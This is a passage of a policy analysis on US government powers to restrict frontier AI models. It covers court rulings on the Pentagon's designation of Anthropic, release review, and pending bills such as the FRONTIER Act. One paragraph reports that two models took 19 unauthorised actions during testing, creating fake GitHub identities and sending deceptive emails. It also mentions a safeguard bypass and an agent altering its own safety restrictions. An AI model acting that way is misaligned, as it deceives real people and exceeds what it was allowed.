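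Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) The majority stressed that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Lin had seen little significance in such incidents. In one, a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the overseas operation.

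| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create a supply-chain risk under the statute? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, and the company's motives did not matter |
| Did the government punish the company's speech? | Yes | No, it excluded the company for refusing a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, because it had no hearing beforehand | Yes, because the Pentagon gave prompt notice and then let it contest the decision |

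Differences in the statutes' wording explain part of the conflict. The government told the appeals court that the two designations were distinct actions under different laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But those differences don't explain why the courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's reasons for acting.

On the question of abuse, the most worrying part of the appeals ruling is its definition of a risk. The statute covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works. The majority took the word to require only skilful control, not bad intent, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a technology trade association whose members have an obvious interest in a narrow reading. Judge Karen Henderson, who had no such interest, objected in her dissent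 that a contractor would then become a risk as soon as it was willing and able to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon thought unreasonable.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

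### Is the problem review, or discretion?

Defenders of release review can reply that the Pentagon dispute shows the danger of unchecked discretion. Hegseth threatened Anthropic and Lutnick restricted Fable 5 without a release-review law, and both men would keep the powers they used if Congress refused to pass one. A statute that specified when officials could hold back a model and required them to justify doing so to a judge might leave developers safer than they are now. Conner takes roughly this view and wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. On the libertarian side, Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that limits on the government's power to sanction AI companies are as urgent as limits on the companies.

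This is a good reply, but the Pentagon case shows how heavily it relies on the law. The statute before Lin already defined a supply-chain risk and required Hegseth to find that nothing less intrusive would work, yet he went ahead with no record of having considered any alternative. Lin suspended the measures 27 days after Trump's announcement, which is fast for a court, but she took six months to reach a final ruling. An established company with many products can survive that delay, but a developer whose new model is only a few months ahead of its rivals might not.

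Judges can also do little when a developer quietly changes its model's answers to please an official, because courts review refusals and the developer never receives one.

### Small developers and the rules they couldn't read

Any compulsory review tends to favour large companies, because testing a small company's model costs about as much as testing a large one's. If a review cost $20 million, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.04% of it, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. If the government also keeps the rules secret, companies that have seen them gain a second advantage, because only they know what to prepare.

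The White House framework created that second advantage. A source cited by Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed it. The source also said that the framework's two main criteria, "state-of-the-art" ability and a risk to national security, had no clear definition. So even those companies might have struggled to tell which of their models the framework covered.

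Companies that work with open-weight models weren't sure whether they could submit a model at all. Some thought the exemption for open models could hurt them more than inclusion, because customers might prefer closed models that the government had approved. Others pointed out that the exemption would help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer hurdles.

The exemption spares some of the leading laboratories' cheapest competitors, which counts against the view that those laboratories wrote the framework to suit themselves. The feared marketing advantage also depends on customers learning which models have passed, and officials have not published a list. There is good evidence that the government treated small developers unequally, but there is not yet good evidence that they lost customers as a result.

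David Sacks directs the same suspicion at Anthropic. Axios reported in December that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The plan would make outside tests and risk assessments compulsory, and Anthropic can afford both. But the company's June framework would exempt most developers with less than $500 million of annual AI revenue. For a developer just above that line, the hypothetical $20 million review would cost 4% of revenue, a burden it could probably survive. Regulatory capture is therefore a more serious concern for Anthropic's medium-sized rivals than for start-ups. The concern applies at least as much to the existing framework, because small companies can't object to a document they have never seen, whereas they could read a bill and lobby against it.

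Anthropic's position on open-weight models has attracted similar criticism. In July, Nvidia organised an open letter against restricting these models, on the grounds that they create competition and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). Restrictions would remove some of Anthropic's competitors. But Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because it sells chips to the businesses that run open-weight models.

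### What a month costs

The break-even calculation in the drug-approval comparison counted the public benefit lost on each day of review. Critics add that AI models go out of date quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and had given Mythos 5.1 to selected organisations by 24 September. The gaps were 63 days and at most 107 days. A 30-day review would take up nearly half of the first gap and more than a quarter of the second.

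Those fractions overstate the harm from delay. If every model comes out 30 days late, each one stays current for as long as before, because its successor is late too. The public is always a month behind where it would otherwise have been, but it doesn't lose half of each model's useful life.

Review delays add up if work on the next model has to wait for the review to end. Nolan cites an Axios report that the framework would keep submitted models in high-security environments and limit employees' access to them. Developers use their newest models to help build the next ones, so a company locked out of its own model for 30 days might start the next project late, and after four models it could be 120 days behind.

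People who worry about AI systems building better AI systems would call slower progress a benefit. Amodei has proposed a longer wait for this reason, and Nolan notes that many earlier proposals overlooked companies' internal use of unreleased models. The objection to delay therefore depends partly on whether slower progress is harmful.

### Chinese models

Each month of delay does more harm if a foreign rival does not wait. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and the AI Security Institute estimated in July that open-weight models trailed closed ones at hacking by only 4 to 7 months. If American developers waited 30 days and Chinese developers did not, the Americans would lose between a seventh and a quarter of that lead.

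How much a review shortens the American lead depends on how Chinese developers keep up. In July, the Trump administration promoted claims that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over such copying. If the claims are right, delaying an American model also delays the Chinese model that copies it, so the lead shrinks by less than the length of the review.

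Masnick reports that several people he consulted could not see how Moonshot could have trained K3 on Fable 5's answers, because Fable 5 had been out for so short a time. It was available to the public for three days in June and then not again until July, the month Moonshot announced K3. That left little time to collect answers and train a large model on them, although Moonshot could have used them in a late stage of training. If Masnick's contacts are right, Chinese developers would keep advancing while American models were under review.

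The existence of Chinese models is a strong objection to a long review but a weak one to a short review of a model that is clearly ahead of them, because even a few months' head start helps defenders.

If the government tried to close the gap by restricting Chinese models inside the United States, hackers abroad would still have the weights, and American defenders would lose a cheap tool. Masnick also objects on commercial grounds. He compares open-weight models to Linux, which runs much of the internet, and expects developers elsewhere to build on the Chinese models if Americans withdraw from the competition.

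### Who gets the strongest tools

Staged release is meant to give defenders a head start, but it also gives a small group abilities that everyone else lacks. That group includes the government, which has its own interests. The NSA, which sets the threshold for review, also spies on foreign computer systems. When such an agency finds a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for its own operations. If it keeps the flaw secret, hospitals and banks stay exposed to anyone else who finds it. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done this with a frontier model, but it would be unlikely to disclose it.

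The order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the NSA and NASA began deploying Mythos around April, when Anthropic was withholding it from the general public. Judge Lin mentioned the reports because they were hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was a saboteur. Critics of unequal access can use the same reports to argue that officials secured access for themselves while most defenders had none.

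Testers with privileged access can also cause harm. In July, Nolan reports, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing them. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and turned off important safeguards. A review that requires more such testing exposes people to some of the danger earlier, although it may also reveal the behaviour before millions of people have the model.

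The main reply is that equal access would give attackers new models as early as defenders. Anthropic had also set up its own unequal access before the government had any scheme. Early access is easiest to defend for companies such as Microsoft, whose fixes also protect people without it. It is much harder to defend for a bank that fixes only its own network or an intelligence agency with no duty to report what it finds, and none of these arguments would justify it for a political party.

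Representative Lori Trahan wants to keep early review out of the intelligence agencies. Nolan reports that she has argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". That would reduce the conflict of interest, but the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers is one of the main reasons to involve the government.

### Liability, enforcement and resilience

Critics of letting the state hold back new models usually prefer to punish people who misuse them, make developers pay for some of the damage, and prepare society to withstand the remaining harm.

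Enforcement is the most familiar of these. Breaking into a hospital's network is a crime whether or not the hacker used AI, and prosecuting the hacker doesn't restrict lawful users. Prosecution works badly against someone in a country that won't hand over suspects, and worse against a foreign government. Liability holds the developer responsible, but as discussed in the case for holding models back, it does little when the damage exceeds what a company can pay.

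Resilience means making attacks less damaging when they succeed. A hospital that keeps offline backups and can run on paper for two days may recover from an attack that would otherwise have destroyed its records. These measures protect it equally well whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or a stolen copy, and they give no official power over what models may say.

The AI researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan defended this approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of it automating AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on its capability, which leaves time to adapt. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want governments to reform institutions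 to support it.

When an open-weight equivalent is only months away, better defences can prevent more damage than restricting access to a model. Suppose a model would let attackers cause $100 million of damage a day, and an open-weight equivalent will appear in five months. A gate that worked perfectly until then would prevent about $15 billion of damage. Defences that cut the damage by 30% over the following two years would prevent about $22 billion. The comparison changes if the danger is a single catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic in the first five months, because later defences cannot undo it.

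Hacking is also a hard case for the claim that there is time to adapt. Kapoor and his colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Hacking is highly checkable, since an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, so AI is likely to keep improving at it quickly. Organisations that adapt slowly are more often the targets than the attackers. A criminal group can adopt a new model in an afternoon, while a public hospital may need months to approve an update.

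For that reason, resilience may need some early warning from developers. Loesel's preferred alternative would provide it without giving the government a veto. Developers would continue to give CAISI their models voluntarily and, as Ball and Frazier propose, would share any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. The government could then warn the owners of vulnerable systems, and the developer would still decide when to launch. This avoids most of the opportunities for abuse, provided that officials do not punish a developer that refuses. But it offers no protection from a developer that launches despite the warning.

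## Rules that would limit the power

Loesel's early-warning scheme guards against abuse by giving the government no veto. Congress could instead grant a veto and limit how officials use it. Most proposals choose from the same seven safeguards, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick followed almost none of them when he restricted Fable 5.

### Seven safeguards and their costs

If the criteria are public, a developer knows in advance which abilities could keep a model off the market. Otherwise, the developer has to ask officials what they want, which may have nothing to do with safety. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues pressed the administration about its opaque standards (Office of Sen. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). But a developer can train a model to score just below a published threshold, and foreign hackers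 can learn from the criteria which abilities worry American officials. Officials could reduce both problems by publishing which abilities and what level of danger count, while keeping the test questions secret.

A written finding commits an official to a reason and its evidence, so he can't act on a grudge and invent a justification later. Writing one takes time in an emergency, and a finding that explains how a safeguard fails could teach attackers to defeat it. A finding is also weak protection if nobody checks it. The Pentagon supported its designation of Anthropic with a four-page memo, but Judge Lin still found that the government had punished the company for its speech.

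Approving a model automatically when a review deadline passes prevents officials from blocking it by never finishing the review. The public bears the risk when the agency is busy. If the agency can examine two models a month and four arrive in the same week, a 30-day limit would release two of them unexamined. Pausing the deadline whenever an application is incomplete would help, but a reviewer who wants more time can then keep finding gaps, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide.

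Automatic expiry similarly limits orders that are already in force. Officials must justify a restriction again to keep it, so it cannot continue through inaction. But a danger may last longer than the order, and renewals can become routine.

An appeal to a court prevents officials from being the only judges of their own decisions. Courts are slow, however, and a mistake about whether to suspend an order during the case can do harm before the case ends. Attackers may get the model if a judge suspends a justified order, and the developer permanently loses sales if she leaves an unjustified one in place.

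Notice to Congress helps most when a developer is reluctant to sue officials who will also review its next model, because members of Congress can question those officials without a lawsuit. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to consider a power to override restrictions. An override would probably have to be a law, which the president could veto. Notice alone has few drawbacks apart from the risk of leaks, but it does little if the majority in Congress doesn't want to embarrass the president.

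Finally, having one body test models and another restrict them keeps officials who want a model withdrawn from writing the evidence against it. But it also lets a second office block action, so a danger that the testers fail to recognise may go unrestricted. In the United States, the separation would also be weak if the two bodies were CAISI and BIS, because both answer to the Commerce Secretary.

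### The Atlantic Council's proposal

The Atlantic Council combines six of these safeguards in its analysis of the Fable 5 shutdown. It leaves out the rule on silence because its proposal concerns models that the public already uses.

It begins with published criteria for restricting such a model. At a minimum, these would set out:

- the abilities that trigger a review;
- the severity that separates a bug the developer can patch from a national-security emergency;
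- how much notice a developer gets before an order takes effect;
- how the developer can appeal against an order or have it narrowed.

The Atlantic Council wanted the Commerce Department to put the criteria in the framework due on 1 August. It then wanted Congress to write them into law, because a later administration can undo executive measures. The White House kept the framework private, so legislation is the more promising route.

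CAISI would evaluate models, BIS would enforce restrictions only if CAISI issued a written finding, and CISA would contribute information about threats. The Atlantic Council prefers CAISI to the NSA as lead evaluator because evaluation by a standards body under public agreements is more transparent than a classified benchmark. It concedes that CAISI would have to grow first and notes that CAISI had no confirmed director at the time.

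The hardest rule for officials to meet would require a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before they could suspend public access to a widely used model. The commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers would receive the finding within 48 hours. The suspension would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The Atlantic Council takes these ideas from the written findings and congressional notices that sanctions and foreign-investment laws already require.

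It also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if what they disclose can trigger enforcement. Suppose a developer's staff discover a jailbreak two weeks after a launch. Currently, they can ask CAISI to help test the fix without penalty. If CAISI's finding could take the model off the market, the company's lawyers would probably tell them to fix the problem without telling CAISI.

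To prevent this, the Atlantic Council says the thresholds for review should not depend on what companies volunteer. A standard CAISI test of every leading model would meet that condition, and a frank developer would be no more likely to face a review than a secretive one. This would solve only part of the problem, because the proposal requires a finding from CAISI before enforcement, and CAISI would base that finding partly on what it had learned from the developer. A legal duty to report would make silence riskier, but companies would then treat the testers more like inspectors than colleagues.

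### Fable 5 under those rules

| | June 2026 | Under the Atlantic Council's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Lutnick published none and gave no reason | Published criteria separate a patchable bug from an emergency |
| Who judges the danger? | The Commerce Department, with no published assessment | CAISI, in writing, before BIS can act |
| Warning to the developer | 90 minutes at most | A published notice period |
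| Notice to Congress | Four House members were still asking for the evidence on 18 June | Four committees have the finding by 14 June |
| Appeal | Private negotiation | A defined procedure |
| Latest end date | Whenever BIS chose | 12 July, unless officials produce new evidence |

Requiring a finding would have made the most difference. Amazon's researchers had demonstrated what someone might do with Fable 5, but nobody has published evidence that anyone was doing it. CAISI, which would have had to write the finding, reportedly considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. The order would therefore probably have failed on the public evidence. The Atlantic Council more cautiously says the restriction might still have happened, which is possible if officials had evidence they have kept secret.

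The 30-day limit would not have shortened the shutdown, because Lutnick lifted the order after 18 days, but it might have changed the terms. On 30 June, Anthropic would have known that refusing the government's conditions could prolong the shutdown by no more than 12 days unless there was new evidence. At $50 million a day, the invented figure used earlier, that is $600 million. In reality, the company had no such upper limit.

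A standard that requires ongoing harm can be too strict. If the bypass had opened up the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, officials would have had to wait until attackers used it widely. A standard based on risk lets officials act earlier, but they can also more easily claim to have met it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main House bill adopts a standard based on risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has six steps:

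1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk exists.
2. He gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explains in writing why the danger is too urgent for that.
3. He issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days, and sends it to committees of Congress within three days.
4. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request, and he has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
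5. If he then makes a full written finding, he can issue a final order for 90 days. He can renew it repeatedly, with a new finding each time.
6. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this covers a present risk of a disaster that may still be years away, so the test is looser than the word "imminent" suggests.

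The bill's best safeguard is that the Secretary must state at the start of an order what would lead him to lift it, and must lift it once the developer has met those conditions or the danger has passed. Suppose the bill had been law in June, and Fable 5 had used enough computing power in training to fall under it. If the bypass was the only danger, Anthropic's new classifier would have entitled the company to get its model back. Lutnick would have found it much harder to hold out for promises about future models.

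The bill provides weaker limits through the courts. No judge could review a provisional order unless the developer claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. A provisional order served on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July without review, well after the real shutdown ended. A final order issued on 27 July could have run until 25 October. The Secretary of Commerce, or an officer he chooses, would hold the hearing between the two orders inside the Commerce Department.

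The same Secretary also controls the testing. He must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, whom he appoints and can overrule. The bill gives CAISI no role. Before making a finding, the Secretary must apply any methods he has published for assessing models, but if he has published none, he can skip the technical assessment, which gives him a reason not to publish any.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action taken for that reason. This would prevent much of the improvisation of June 2026, but the clause would not cover an official who claimed a smaller danger, such as diversion to a foreign army's intelligence service. That official could still try export controls. Lutnick gave no reason, so to sue under the clause, Anthropic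 would first have had to prove what his reason was. The Center for American Progress's proposal would avoid this problem by requiring disclosure and access to the courts whatever authority officials use.

The bill grew out of a longer discussion draft by the same two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. That draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is dated 2 June, the day Trump signed his executive order. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), its main requirements for the top developers are published safety frameworks, independent audits twice a year and incident reports. After the Fable 5 order, Trahan described the administration's approach as "No law. No process. No oversight." Seven weeks after the draft appeared, she and Obernolte introduced its core,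 the provisions on frontier models, as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and the Senate bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA, order a developer to restrict or shut down a system only after a "covered incident". Such incidents include unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage. An incident need not involve any harm. For example, an AI agent that changed its own safety restrictions without permission would qualify, unless this happened during a test.

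The Secretary's response must be proportionate, but an order has no expiry date. The developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if he does not answer within five days, the bill treats the request as refused. The usual safeguard is to treat official silence as a decision in the applicant's favor. The developer can challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days, but it stays in force in the meantime. Disobeying it could cost up to $20 million a day. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

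Based on the public facts, Lutnick could not have used this bill against Fable 5, because researchers had got the model to do what they asked during a test. But the bill would not have stopped him from using export controls instead. Its sponsors, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, present it as a way to deal with systems that can cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

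The Warner bill that Ted Cruz blocked on 29 September deals instead with the period before release. Its full name is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

An earlier Warner bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act, would have sent models to the NSA rather than to the proposed AI Safety Board. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have to submit a model's weights at least 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. At the minimum rate, a developer earning $10 million a day could ignore the requirement and pay 1% of that amount in fines.

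| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Warner's blocked bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Commerce Secretary | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The board sets standards; the access rule leaves the launch to the developer |
| On what standard? | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident has occurred | The board's enforceable standards |
| For how long? | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No limit | At least 45 days of access before release |
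| With what appeal? | A departmental hearing, then a court once the order is final | Reconsideration, then an appeals court | The access rule creates no refusal to appeal against |
| Status in December 2026 | Not law; sent to House committees on 23 July | Not law; introduced in the House on 23 July | Not law; blocked on 29 September |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two House committees that share the first of these bills. The Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models has not become law either. According to Stan, its negotiators also wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. All of these bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

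The hardest part of the FRONTIER Act to pass may be its override of state laws. The act would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting rules on developers for catastrophic risks. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a much broader ten-year freeze on state AI laws, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

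### Auditors instead of officials

Independent auditors could examine developers without giving a government department early access to every model. Developers would have less reason to fear political demands, because auditors can't withhold licences and don't run for election.

The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit of any developer that, over three years, had more than $50 million of revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. The audit would check whether the developer followed its own safety framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. The developer could pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the result.

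Developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Under Secretary. It would judge whether the developer's safety measures were good enough, which is a more useful question than whether the developer had kept its own promises. Representative Scott Franklin, who supports the bill, says it focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, as quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte. A company must meet both thresholds, so one that had spent $30 billion on AI but had little revenue would escape the stricter check. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if dangerous models became cheaper to build.

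An organisation that depends on its client for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to offset this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke the organisation's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected. The licence need not be revoked if the organisation had warned the developer and recommended an adequate repair, so it also has a reason to warn about everything. Victims of a disaster could sue the organisation only over death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct.

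The organisation would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer, as its client, could not edit an unfavourable report before the government saw it. The public would see only a summary and a redacted copy, which the developer would publish within 30 days. The developer could remove trade secrets, security details and anything that might endanger the public. Officials could challenge excessive redactions, but the bill gives the organisation no right to publish the full report itself.

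The organisation also could not stop a release. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond to recommendations, and the organisation then gives its opinion of that response. The section on verification sets no fine for failing to carry out a recommendation, though the Under Secretary's rules might require some repairs. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who decides whether to issue an order.

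The audits would also follow a six-month schedule rather than the developer's launches. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 were only two months apart, so two generations of a model could appear between reports. The auditing organisation would have to monitor the developer continuously and report within seven days if an earlier favourable judgement no longer held, but the developer could launch without waiting for that report.

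Under their accord with Trump, companies promised to hire auditors by 31 December, but these auditors have even less legal backing, since no law sets their standards or requires anyone to act on their findings. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked for compulsory, independent audits and for standards set by the government instead of the companies. Those changes would make the audits more reliable, but a developer could still release a dangerous model despite an auditor's warning unless an official or a court had the power to stop it.
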